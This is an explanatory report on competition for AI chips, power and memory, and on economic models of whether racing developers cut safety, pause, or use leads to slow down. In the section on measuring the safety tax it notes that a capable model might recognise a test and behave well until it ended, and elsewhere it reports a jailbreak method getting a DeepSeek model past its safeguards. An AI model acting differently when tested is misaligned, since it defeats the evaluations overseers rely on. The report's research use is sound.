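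AI companies can also buy an existing power plant or its output. In 2024, for example, Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of power from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner planned to restart. Reopening a closed plant adds to the electricity supply, but buying a running plant's output mostly takes power from other customers until someone builds a replacement.

### Colossus and its turbines

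xAI has gone further than most in trading legal certainty for speed. After building Colossus 1 in 122 days, it doubled the number of GPUs there within months, from 100,000 to 200,000. For Colossus 2 it needed far more power, so it put gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026, alleging that xAI installed gas turbines in Southaven between August and mid-December 2025 without the air permits that federal law requires. By April, according to the NAACP, the site had at least 27 turbines totaling 495 megawatts. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) summarizes the complaint and cites a report that waits for some large gas turbines now exceed five years. By using many smaller turbines, averaging about 18 megawatts each, xAI had hundreds of megawatts in place in under five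 months.

xAI argued that it didn't need permits because the turbines were mobile. Each sat on a flatbed trailer, and in 2025 the state environmental agency had described them as mobile and temporary. Judge Debra Brown rejected that argument on October 30 and let the case go ahead. She hasn't yet ruled on the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction, and its estimates of the pollution, including about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, remain allegations. The Justice Department had asked her to dismiss the case because the military uses a version of Grok. As Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit Against Data* (2026) recounts, she found national security irrelevant to the question.

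xAI kept expanding despite the lawsuit. It installed 59 turbines in July, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026). In August the company said it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger, permitted power plant, which could take at least a year.

At Anthropic's original rent of $1.25 billion a month, a year's delay to the capacity it covered would have cost SpaceX $15 billion in revenue. Penalties would have to be enormous to outweigh that loss, but an order to shut down the turbines could.

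### Chips across borders

Governments also decide who gets chips. The United States restricts exports of advanced accelerators to China, but in December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, an older model, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Nearly a year later, Nvidia still leaves Chinese data center chips out of its revenue forecast. Its board set up a permanent committee in November to oversee national security and export controls, according to Mynavi News' *NVIDIA、8〜10月期は売上高倍増 フアン氏辞任後の初決算* (2026).

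As long as Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, losing Chinese customers costs it little, and US export controls mostly shift chips to other buyers. Allowing more H200 sales to China would leave fewer chips for those buyers, because the H200 uses the same scarce advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as Nvidia's other AI chips.

Chinese companies are turning to domestic chips. TrendForce expects the capital spending of ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu to rise by more than 80% in 2026, to roughly a ninth of what the five American hyperscalers spend. China's main memory maker, CXMT, has reported sharply higher revenue and plans to grow further in 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *Weekly news roundup* (2026). Export controls may leave China with less compute for several years while giving it a strong reason to build factories that other countries don't control.

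The Gulf states have money and energy but need American permission to import the best chips. In 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI as an early customer. That November, the US government allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each import the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips at the time. By comparison, Musk expects Colossus 2 to hold about 1.2 million chips of that generation by the end of 2026. Building data centers in the Gulf can ease the shortage of power, but they compete with American data centers for the same chips.

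### How far the race is zero-sum

Over the next year or two, competition for the memory used in AI chips is close to zero-sum, meaning that one company can gain only what another loses. Factories can't increase output much in that time, and AMD and Google can't buy memory that Nvidia has reserved.

AI developers also compete with phone and PC makers for memory. When memory makers switch wafers to HBM4, they have less capacity left for phones and PCs, and TSMC says that more expensive components are already hurting consumer markets. The supply of AI chips is growing quickly, too. In November 2025, NVIDIA (2025) said that cloud GPUs had sold out. A year later, its quarterly data center revenue was 2.1 times as high. Some of that increase reflects more expensive products, but NVIDIA's customers clearly got many more chips than the year before, and demand still exceeded supply.

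Rental prices show how tight the market has become. Epoch AI found in May that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% in 2026, and thought growth at Anthropic and OpenAI was the most likely cause. Chips usually become 30% more cost-effective each year, and rents that followed this trend would fall about 23% in a year. A 30% rise therefore leaves rents nearly 70% above the trend.

Component prices have affected accelerators less so far. Nvidia's expected fall in margin means its production costs will rise from about 25 to 28.5 cents per dollar of sales. If costs then stayed the same, Nvidia could get back to a 72.5% margin by raising prices less than 4%.

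There is less evidence about electricity bills. Abbott directed regulators to ensure that data centers lower Texans' bills, and opponents say the projects raise them, but ERCOT hasn't yet published its audit findings. Bills rise when new demand pushes up the price of power, or when utilities build plants and lines and charge other customers for them, so a 474-gigawatt queue doesn't raise bills by itself.

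Over five years, supply can grow because today's orders pay for new factories. TSMC expects its capacity for 2-nanometer chips, its most advanced, to more than double in 2027. It plans to start production at its second Arizona factory that year and at another 3-nanometer factory in Taiwan in early 2028, according to 聯合新聞網. When a company signs a contract for memory, it can leave less for a rival in 2027 but also lead the manufacturer to build a plant that supplies both companies in 2030.

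Manufacturers have good reason to want such contracts before they build. Samsung and SK hynix shares fell 38% from their peaks in three months, to about three times the earnings analysts expect for next year. Investors evidently don't think those profits will last. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also discusses the risk of overcapacity. If AI spending slowed just as the new factories opened, the shortage could turn into a glut. Developers that had waited could then buy compute cheaply while their rivals were still paying 2026 prices.

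Competition continues even when new factories open, partly because early buyers have already reserved some of the new capacity, as Nvidia has at Kinsus. Developers also care about how much compute they have compared with their rivals. If every developer's compute doubles, all of them can train better models, but none gains an advantage over the others.

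## The view that competition for compute makes developers less careful

A developer that wants to get ahead can buy more compute, or it can move compute from safety work to making its models more capable. Economic models mostly support the worry that competition encourages developers to take compute away from safety. They differ on whether cheap or plentiful compute makes the problem worse. That depends largely on how much harder it gets to make AI safe as it becomes more capable, which nobody has measured well.

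### A private prize and a shared disaster

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out the basic argument in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In it, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by skimping on safety. Because the winner gets most of the benefits but a disaster hurts everyone, a team that cuts safety raises its own chance of winning while its rivals bear much of the extra risk.

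Suppose two developers are equally capable. If both are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning, and the winner's AI is safe with a probability of 90%. A careless developer's AI is safe with a probability of only 80%, but its chance of beating a careful rival rises to 70%. If the prize is worth 1 and a disaster destroys it, each developer can expect:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
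| Developer is careful | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Developer is careless | 0.56 | 0.40 |

Each developer does better by being careless, whatever its rival does. But when both are careless, each gets a payoff of 0.40 instead of the 0.45 it would get if both were careful, and the chance of disaster doubles from 10% to 20%.

The result changes if a disaster also makes each developer lose something besides the prize, worth d times as much as the prize. If its rival is careful, a developer that is careless raises the chance of disaster from 10% to 17%, so it gains from carelessness only if d is below about 1.6 (0.11 / 0.07). If its rival is careless, its own carelessness raises the chance only from 17% to 20%, because the rival will probably win and may cause a disaster anyway. It then gains from carelessness as long as d is below about 4.3 (0.13 / 0.03). When d is between 1.6 and 4.3, a developer makes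 the same choice it expects its rival to make.

*Racing to the precipice* finds that extra teams can increase the danger, as can enmity between them (how much each team minds losing to a rival), especially if taking risks matters more than skill. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model for companies and notes that some might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster. In that version, the more capability counts, the smaller the share of its competitive strength a company gives up to reach a given level of safety. So if chips mostly decide who wins, a developer gains less by cutting safety, and one with a large lead in compute can be careful with less risk of losing.

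### When cheaper compute makes AI less safe

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask what the price of compute does to safety. In their model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance (X_p) and safety (X_s):

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

Here p is the performance of the developer's AI, and s is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster. Odds of 9 to 1 mean a 90% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. The exponents α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to compute. If β is 0.5, for example, quadrupling the compute for performance doubles performance.

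The exponent θ (theta) measures the safety tax. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety unless the developer spends more on safety. If θ is 0, better performance makes safety no harder to achieve.

A developer's chance of winning the prize equals its share of total performance. If any developer causes a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every developer suffers a loss.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives:

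s = (A / B^θ) × X_s^α × X_p^(−θβ)

If a price cut lets a developer multiply both kinds of compute by c, its odds of safety change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). The odds fall only if θβ is greater than α, meaning that the harm from higher performance outweighs the benefit of more safety work.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the cutoff for θ is 1. Two developers each start with safety odds of 9 to 1, and both quadruple both kinds of compute:

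| Safety tax (θ) | New odds for each | Chance that one developer is safe | Chance that both are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 9 to 1 | 90% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 12.7 to 1 | 93% | 86% |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 81% |
| 1.5 | 6.4 to 1 | 86% | 75% |

Developers can change how they divide their compute, so Jensen and colleagues calculated how developers would rebalance it when the price changed. For two identical developers, the cutoff stayed at α/β. The researchers checked this by computer at many settings because the model was too complex for a general proof.

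In the example, with θ at 1.5, a developer that quadruples its performance compute can cancel out the harm only by increasing its safety compute eightfold, which keeps the odds at 9 to 1. Safety's share of compute therefore has to keep rising, so a share that started at 5% would need to reach about 46% after four such rounds. A developer in a close race would be under heavy pressure to devote much less than that to safety.

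### How large the safety tax is

The tax could be small or even negative where customers can see whether a product is safe. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, since few people would buy a fast car that often crashed. They also cite a 2022 study by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, in which training for helpfulness and training for harmlessness improved similarly as language models grew.

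That study is weak evidence about advanced AI. It varied the size of models rather than the compute spent on safety, and an assistant that refuses harmful requests may still be unsafe when it runs for weeks with little supervision. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead developers to invest a lot in preventing many kinds of accident, because safety work often improves the product too. But it also argues that they neglect research on rare catastrophes, which does little for this year's product. If so, the safety tax is low for ordinary failures and high for catastrophic ones, and a developer's good record on ordinary failures is little evidence that it will prevent catastrophes.

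The ratio α/β matters as much as the tax. α is small if safety research depends more on careful human thought than on computing power. With α at 0.1 and β at 0.5, cheaper compute would reduce safety whenever θ exceeded 0.2. Automated safety researchers could raise α by turning compute directly into safety work.

In this model, a fall in chip prices affects safety only if developers can then buy more chips. During a chip shortage, a subsidy for every developer would therefore change safety little, while more efficient chips would have their full effect. The shortage itself limits how much compute everyone has, which makes AI safer if θ is above the cutoff and more dangerous if θ is below it.

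### Subsidizing one developer

A government or cloud company could also give cheap compute to a single developer. Jensen and colleagues cite OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft as an example of customers paying different prices. Nvidia's credit support for a data center campus that will serve OpenAI has a similar effect.

In one model, a large enough subsidy to one developer makes the chance of disaster arbitrarily small. A smaller subsidy can increase the danger, because it gives the developer more compute without removing its reason to race. A 1% improvement in performance raises a developer's chance of winning by about 0.25 percentage points when two developers are level, and by 0.24 points when the subsidized developer already has a 60% chance. The gain falls to 0.09 points at 90% and 0.01 points at 99%. Once the rival has almost no chance of winning, the leader can stop racing to improve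 performance and use its subsidized compute for safety.

Reaching that stage takes a very large lead. With β at 0.5, a 90% chance of winning requires nine times the rival's performance, and therefore 81 times as much compute spent on performance. The leading developers are much closer together than that, so real subsidies probably fall in the range where giving one developer more compute could either help or hurt.

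The large-subsidy result also assumes a prize of fixed size. If a better model earns more money even when no rival is close, the leader still has a reason to favor performance. AI developers' revenue does grow as their models improve, which weakens the case for picking a winner.

Choosing which developer to subsidize is harder than it looks. Jensen and colleagues compared subsidies that halved one developer's compute price:

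- **One developer gets more performance from the same compute.** If the safety tax is high, it's better to subsidize the more productive developer than the weaker one, because a larger lead relieves some of the pressure on it. If the tax is high enough, giving nobody a subsidy is best of all. With a low tax and a separate risk of disaster from each developer, helping the weaker one is better, since a developer that falls far behind starts cutting corners.
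- **One developer thinks safety is harder to achieve.** When only the winner can cause a disaster and the two disagree strongly enough, it's better to subsidize the more worried developer. If they disagree only somewhat, that subsidy can reduce safety.
- **One developer thinks a disaster would cost more.** It's often better to subsidize the *less* worried developer. Subsidizing the worried one can push its rival into cutting safety to keep up. Subsidizing the less worried one eases the pressure on it, and the worried one won't cut safety much in response.

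The last result weakens the case for giving cheap compute to the developer with the best reputation for safety. It doesn't show that doing so is usually a mistake, because the answer depends on the settings, and nobody knows which are right.

### How much slower developers might go together

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives dates and probabilities for the race from the arrival of the automated coder to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three developers choose what share of their compute to use for making AI more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. The risk of catastrophe depends on how capable the AI is, how fast it is improving, and how much developers have learned from safety research so far.

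When the three developers race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a shared rule that sets the same research share for each of them, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 5.8%. The rule maximizes their combined expected payoff, so it doesn't count the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

The gap arises because a developer loses more and gains less by delaying alone than by delaying with the others. If one of three racing developers takes a month longer, it loses about 2.5% of its expected payoff because it is less likely to win, and another 0.25% because a later payoff is worth less. The delay also makes catastrophe less likely, which is worth about 2.75% to that developer, so it breaks even and has no reason to slow down further. If all three take a month longer, nobody loses ground, so each loses only 0.25% and gains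 about 8.25%, because all three delays reduce the risk.

Gan writes the condition for a racing developer to accept another month of delay as:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

V is how much the total hazard, a measure of accumulated risk, would fall if every developer took the month. N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize. κ measures how much a head start helps. With three developers, r at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at one half, the right side is about 8.3%. Under the common rule, it is just r, or 0.25%.

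### What Gan assumes

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs. They come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which also supplied the number of companies and the effect of a safety regime that Gan used to set the productivity of safety research. Gan assumed that:

- racing developers put 50% of their compute into capability research
- their compute doubles every six months
- AI research becomes ten times as fast by the end of the period for the same compute
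- the prize makes up half of the industry's value
- half of baseline safety learning needs no compute, and the other half doubles when safety's share of compute quadruples.

Gan then chose the value of κ that makes the developers race at exactly the assumed speed. At this value, a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain the assumed speed, and how much a common rule would then achieve, but it can't show that competition makes developers race. The 69 months and the 5.8% are results of the model and depend on all of these assumptions.

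Gan repeated the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The table gives both versions. Gan doesn't say how long the period under a common rule lasts in the 25% case, but the paper's formula for arrival dates gives about 48 months.

| | 75% case | 25% case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe when racing (assumed) | 75% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
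| Length of the period when racing (assumed) | 18 months | 18 months |
| Length under a common rule | 69 months | about 48 months |
| Compute spent on capability research under a common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| Part of the gap in risk that the contest for the prize explains, on average | 65% | 44% |

The rest of the gap arises because each developer counts only a third of the risk it adds. In the 75% case, removing only the contest would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 12%. Keeping the contest but making each developer count all the risk from its own research would reduce it to 33%. The two causes strengthen each other, so the share of the gap attributed to each depends on which is removed first. The table averages the two orders.

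In the 25% case, the contest also has to be much weaker to produce the same race. By Gan's formula, a year's head start would multiply a developer's odds by only about 1.1. The two cases assume different levels of danger but the same market for AI, so neither value of κ measures how much being first is worth.

The common rule would nearly halt capability research, limiting it to less than a thousandth of developers' compute. Developers would still finish in under six years because their compute keeps doubling and grows almost 3,000-fold. If hyperscalers stopped increasing their spending in 2028, compute would grow far more slowly, and developers would take much longer to finish under the same rule. A milder rule that delayed AI by at most 12 months would reduce the risk only from 75% to 47%.

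More spending on safety reduces risk less when developers remain free to race than when a common rule limits their speed. If each developer had to spend 25% of its compute on safety, they would raise capability research from 50% to 75% of compute by taking compute from customers, and the chance of catastrophe would be 53.6%. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, it would be 4.1%. For this reason, Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, to leave the race as fast as before. Restraint by a single developer also achieves little. If one developer cut its capability research to 0.06% of compute, the level under the common rule, its rivals would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%.

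### More developers, or more compute for each

In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing developers, 75% with three, and 81% with four. Each new developer brings its own compute, so total compute also grows. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models firms that divide a fixed pool of resources, which is closer to the chip shortage of 2026. It also finds that more firms make the race riskier, because each puts a larger share of its resources into speed.

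Their model differs from Jensen and colleagues' on whether more compute helps. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical level. UChicago Harris (2026) explains that when there are few firms, extra resources may let them do more safety work alongside their other research. In that case, a limit on compute could increase the risk. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the ones that remain.

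Above the critical number, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. The earlier example with two developers shows how this can happen. If each developer would lose three times the prize in a disaster, two careless developers each expect −0.20 (0.40 − 0.2 × 3). A developer that quits gives up the prize but still faces a 20% risk from its rival, so it expects −0.60, or −0.30 if the rival then becomes careful. Neither gains by quitting, though both would be better off if the race had never begun.

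*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the "suicide region" and proposes making a company liable for disasters it causes. A private penalty deters carelessness more than a shared loss of the same size, because a company avoids the whole penalty by being careful. In the two-developer example, a shared loss has to exceed 4.3 times the prize to make carelessness a bad choice whatever the rival does. If only the developer that caused the disaster bore the loss, that threshold would fall to about 1.9 times the prize.

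*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that liability can discourage developers from risking extinction, even though nobody would be left to collect, because smaller disasters come from the same failures of alignment. A company can't know in advance whether a failure would kill everyone or only bankrupt it, so the threat of bankruptcy gives it a reason to prevent both. This works only if courts can make the company pay, and the most they can collect is what it owns.

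Gan considers a different remedy, in which developers immediately publish all their findings on AI capability. Nobody can then get ahead, and each developer's research affects the risk from everyone's AI, so developers slow to the pace they would keep under the common rule. Gan acknowledges that real open-source releases come late and leave out some research. Such releases also reach foreign rivals, which the model doesn't include.

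### When danger makes rivals more careful

Competition doesn't always lead to a race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed at any time and see each other's progress. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm gets ahead of that research. A disaster would end both firms' profits.

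Let a be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, b the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of a racing firm's speed. If the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, two cutoffs determine what happens:

- Below (1 − g)(a − b), the firms can't sustain a permanent agreement to keep pace with safety research.
- Between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, both racing and restraint are stable.
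- Above (1 − g)a, restraint is stable and an all-out race isn't.

When a is 2, b is 1 and g is 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If faster safety research raises g to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Restraint then becomes possible at much lower levels of risk, because a firm that waits for the research gives up less progress.

Moderate risk matters most for competition over compute, because the same firms with the same chips could end up either racing or showing restraint. Each firm would prefer mutual restraint but will race if it expects its rival to, so moderate risk doesn't guarantee care. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms know how dangerous the technology is, which is optimistic for AI. Low risk encourages racing, so firms that wrongly believed the risk was low would race too.

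They also count only the profits a disaster would destroy. Executives who cared about everyone else's losses would find restraint easier to sustain.

Secrecy makes restraint harder in the middle range. If a firm doing safety research advances at half the speed of one that races, a firm that can hide its progress for six months can build a lead worth three months of racing before its rival notices. Outside evaluators who monitor unreleased models would help rivals notice sooner. Armstrong and colleagues concluded the opposite, that teams take more risks when they know more about one another. In their model, each team makes one choice and can't respond to what others do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond, so information also helps them punish cheating. That model seems closer to an industry in which companies adjust their plans every few months.

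Transparency doesn't always end a race, even when firms can respond to what they learn. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can't restart once they stop. Every equilibrium ends the race at a finite point if firms see immediately when a rival stops, but they may never stop if they find out too slowly. When firms also doubt that their rival would ever stop, low trust makes disaster certain, and moderate trust allows either an immediate stop or a race to disaster. Better monitoring can do harm at moderate trust, because each firm may prefer to wait until it sees the other stop.

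*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for the idea that rivals copy each other. It describes a laboratory game in which participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A rival's unsafe choice in one round strongly predicted a participant's unsafe choice in the next, while the participant's own previous choice had little effect on average. Participants chose unsafe development less often when they personally bore the highest risk, but the difference was not statistically significant. A company with a board, customers and safety staff might behave differently from people in a game.

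### The missing market for chips

None of these models includes competition for scarce chips. Jensen and colleagues let each developer buy as much compute as it wants at a given price. Gan gives each developer a supply that grows automatically, and Fudenberg and Koh leave compute out. The models all show how competition to build the best AI affects safety, so the claim that competition for chips reduces safety needs a further argument.

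The best argument for this view is that being ahead helps a developer get more compute. A developer that falls behind earns less revenue to spend on chips and may lose its place in the queue for years. If so, scarcity makes a head start more valuable. In Gan's model, doubling κ raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 81%, and halving it lowers that chance to 49%. Scarcity could therefore increase the pressure to race while also slowing everyone down, and the models don't show which effect is larger.

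Commitments to buy compute could add to the pressure. Anthropic, for example, would have to pay most of what it has promised even if it paused its research. A developer that would go bankrupt if it slowed down also has less to lose in a disaster, which is equivalent to a lower d in the two-developer example. This is a plausible extension of the models rather than one of their results.

Jensen and colleagues also assume that no developer can enter or leave the race. Cheap compute would probably attract new competitors, and expensive compute would drive weaker ones out. In most of the models, more competitors make the race riskier, so cheap compute could be more dangerous than the cutoff of α/β suggests. New entry could also weaken the case for a large subsidy, if a new rival with its own rich backer replaced the one that gave up.

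Better data on how safety responds to compute would do more than another model to settle the dispute. Taking logarithms of Jensen and colleagues' safety equation gives:

log s = log A + α log X_s − θ log p

A developer could train models at several levels of performance, vary the safety compute at each level, and measure how often each model behaves dangerously in tests. The results would give estimates of α and θ, and ordinary training experiments could give an estimate of β. If θ turned out to be well below α/β, there would be much less reason to fear cheap compute, at least for the failures those tests can detect. But tests can't directly measure the odds of a catastrophe, and a capable model might recognize a test and behave well until it ended.

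## The view that building sooner is safer

Some people who worry about catastrophic AI still want developers to move quickly and governments to help them get chips. They argue that AI will improve more gradually if it arrives while compute is scarce, that unused computing capacity would build up during a pause, and that a careful developer or country needs a long lead to be able to slow down. Plentiful compute could also help safety researchers, and large data centers are easy to inspect. These arguments give some reason to use existing chips sooner or to give more of them to careful developers, but much less reason to increase the world's supply.

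### Compute overhang

The best-known version of the argument comes from OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023. In a passage that the forum post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* reproduces, OpenAI wrote that many of its staff thought the safest outcome was for AGI to arrive soon and then take off slowly. Takeoff is the period in which the first AGI gives way to much more powerful successors. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

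1. A slow takeoff is safer, because researchers have longer to learn how to control the new systems and society has longer to adapt.
2. Scarce compute slows takeoff, because developers can then run and improve the first AGI only as fast as new chips arrive.
3. The world's stock of compute keeps growing whether or not anyone has worked out how to build AGI.

If all three are true, an AGI that arrives sooner should take off more slowly. Hadshar and Lintz, in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, add that for building sooner to be safer, time during takeoff has to be worth more than time before it. Suppose takeoff starts three years earlier and lasts one year longer as a result. Researchers lose 36 months of preparation and gain 12 months with the systems they are worried about, so each month gained has to be worth more than three months lost.

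Suppose the first advanced AI needs 100 units of compute, which is all the world has today. Developers also need the right method, which they find either now or in three years.

| | World's compute when AI arrives | Increase available at once | Wait until AI can use ten times its original compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method found now, compute doubles yearly | 100 | none | 3.3 years |
| Method found in three years, compute doubles yearly | 800 | 8-fold | 4 months |
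| Method found in three years, compute quadruples yearly | 6,400 | 64-fold | none |

Finding the method early leads to a slower takeoff. Building chips faster has the opposite effect.

Building compute faster doesn't improve safety if chips are the only thing missing, because it shortens both the time before takeoff and the takeoff itself. Suppose developers already know the method but have 100 units of compute and need 800. They reach 800 in three years if compute doubles every year, and in 18 months if it quadruples every year. They have no spare compute at that point in either case. A further tenfold increase then takes 3.3 years at the slower rate and 20 months at the faster one.

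### The $7 trillion plan

In early 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors to raise up to $7 trillion for making AI chips. Lovely, in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, predicted that he wouldn't get the money, but pointed out that even seeking it was hard to reconcile with what OpenAI had written a year earlier. Astral Codex Ten made the same objection. Building the best AI that current chips allow keeps progress gradual only if the chip supply grows slowly, and Altman wanted to increase it all at once.

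The objection is right, and it has become more relevant since it was made. ICICI Bank Research projects that the five hyperscalers will spend about $5.5 trillion between 2026 and 2030. This spending pays for data centers rather than chip factories, but it adds to the stock of compute that a later method could use.

Defenders of the build-out have one good reply, which is that unspent money can also pile up. If investors held back until someone demonstrated AGI, they might then increase spending tenfold, and Hadshar and Lintz list a sudden rise in available capital among the things that could cause a jump. Spending the money now uses up that reserve. But new chip factories take four to five years, so even a very large increase in spending would add compute slowly, while developers can switch chips that are already running to a new method in weeks or months. Building early therefore replaces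 a reserve of money with a reserve of chips that developers can use much sooner.

People also disagree about how large the overhang is today. A commenter on the *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* post was puzzled by OpenAI's claim, because if AGI came very soon, developers could still use much more compute. That seems right for 2026, because final training runs use a tiny share of the world's AI compute. Other companies use most of the rest, but they would rent it out for a high enough price, as SpaceX did with Colossus 1.

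It's also unclear how often overhangs cause jumps. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* found none among technologies that depend heavily on one input, such as engines for vehicles or steel for large structures. A comment on the forum copy of the post gives land speed records as a partial exception, though that jump didn't last. This is mild evidence against the worry. AI could be different, since a developer can run the same software on more chips without redesigning it, while an engineer has to redesign a car to fit a bigger engine.

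The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that OpenAI has come to see AGI as a series of steady improvements rather than a sudden jump, and wants to learn about safety from the systems it already has. If progress is that steady, avoiding an overhang is a weaker reason for a developer to hurry.

In the 2023 passage, OpenAI also claimed that shorter timelines make coordination easier. Fewer developers would have to agree if AGI came soon, but this helps only if they do coordinate. Another commenter thought the release of ChatGPT had brought AGI closer while making the race worse.

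### When a pause ends

The overhang argument is also used against pausing AI research. If chipmakers keep working while researchers stop, the researchers will have far more compute when they start again. The forum post *Against “argument from overhang risk”* distinguishes two claims that people often confuse: that the extra compute makes a pause harmful, and that it only makes a pause less useful than it looks.

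*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) provides a way to compare them. It uses the scenario from Gan's model of racing developers, which covers the 18 months after an automated coder arrives and has a 75% chance of catastrophe if developers go at full speed. Four times as much compute makes research twice as fast.

If a developer pauses for 12 months at the start and its compute quadruples in that time, it resumes at twice the speed. By Gan's formula, the remaining work then takes about 11 months instead of 18. The overhang cancels more than half of the delay, so the developer finishes only about five months later than it would have without the pause.

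In this model, the pause still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything about safety, because the developer spends less time with its most dangerous AI models before the period ends. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the developer then spends a year holding an AI model that is already dangerous.

This result assumes that each advance carries the same risk however quickly it happens. People who worry about overhang think a rushed advance is more dangerous, because nobody has time to understand one model before training the next. Safety research during the pause, however, reduces the danger. In Gan's scenario, a year of research at the usual level cuts the danger at any given capability to 36% of what it was. But because the developer catches up after the pause, it reaches the final milestone with only about five extra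 months of safety research, which cuts the danger there to 64%.

On these figures, catching up cancels the benefit of the extra safety research only if doubling the speed of an advance makes it more than 2.8 times as dangerous. If safety research were half as productive, the threshold would be 1.7 times. Nobody has measured how much speed adds to the danger or how productive safety research is. But the calculation suggests that a pause is most likely to backfire if it starts late, produces little safety research and ends with no limit on speed.

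Some commenters on the same post expect hardware progress to slow if the leading developers stop buying chips for bigger training runs, but others point out that customers will want more and more compute to run existing models. Most AI compute isn't used to train leading models, so chip production probably wouldn't collapse. It might well slow, though, because hyperscalers are borrowing on the expectation that better models will bring in more revenue.

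Growing compute causes a second problem if two countries agree to pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a country with a six-month lead over a rival that might secretly resume research. If the rival resumed at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. If it resumed a year later, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it would have more compute. If inspectors take ten months to discover a violation, they would discover in time one that began in the first month, but not one that began a year later.

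In Gan's example, both countries can gain from the agreement and have no reason to cheat for about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an international agreement, includes a five-year pause. Freezing the supply of compute as well would keep the catch-up time from shrinking.

In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% when both countries race, 27% if they pause together for a year and continue safety research, and 7% if they do so for two years. But these figures depend on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere once one country finishes safely. If the rival's AI remains dangerous until the rival finishes too, the risk with a two-year pause is still 79%.

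### Using a lead to slow down

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that democracies need a commanding lead over China by 2028, partly to keep powerful AI away from an authoritarian government. It also argues that a close race would push companies to release models without enough testing and make governments afraid to regulate them. Anthropic wants tighter export controls and less copying of American models, which it thinks could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder, told Congress that winning the race was "necessary but not sufficient", since AI systems can be dangerous whoever builds them.

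A lead makes AI safer only if the leader is more careful than its rivals and uses the lead to slow down. Anthropic offers some evidence that American developers are more careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In US government tests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These results concern misuse, though, and are weak evidence of who would be better at controlling a much more capable system.

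Current leads are short. Anthropic puts the best American models "at least several months" ahead. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that Chinese companies were about six months behind, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*. The AI Futures Project estimates four to eight months, but thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up would take longer than the lead because the rival makes much of its progress by copying the leader, and has less left to copy as it gets closer.

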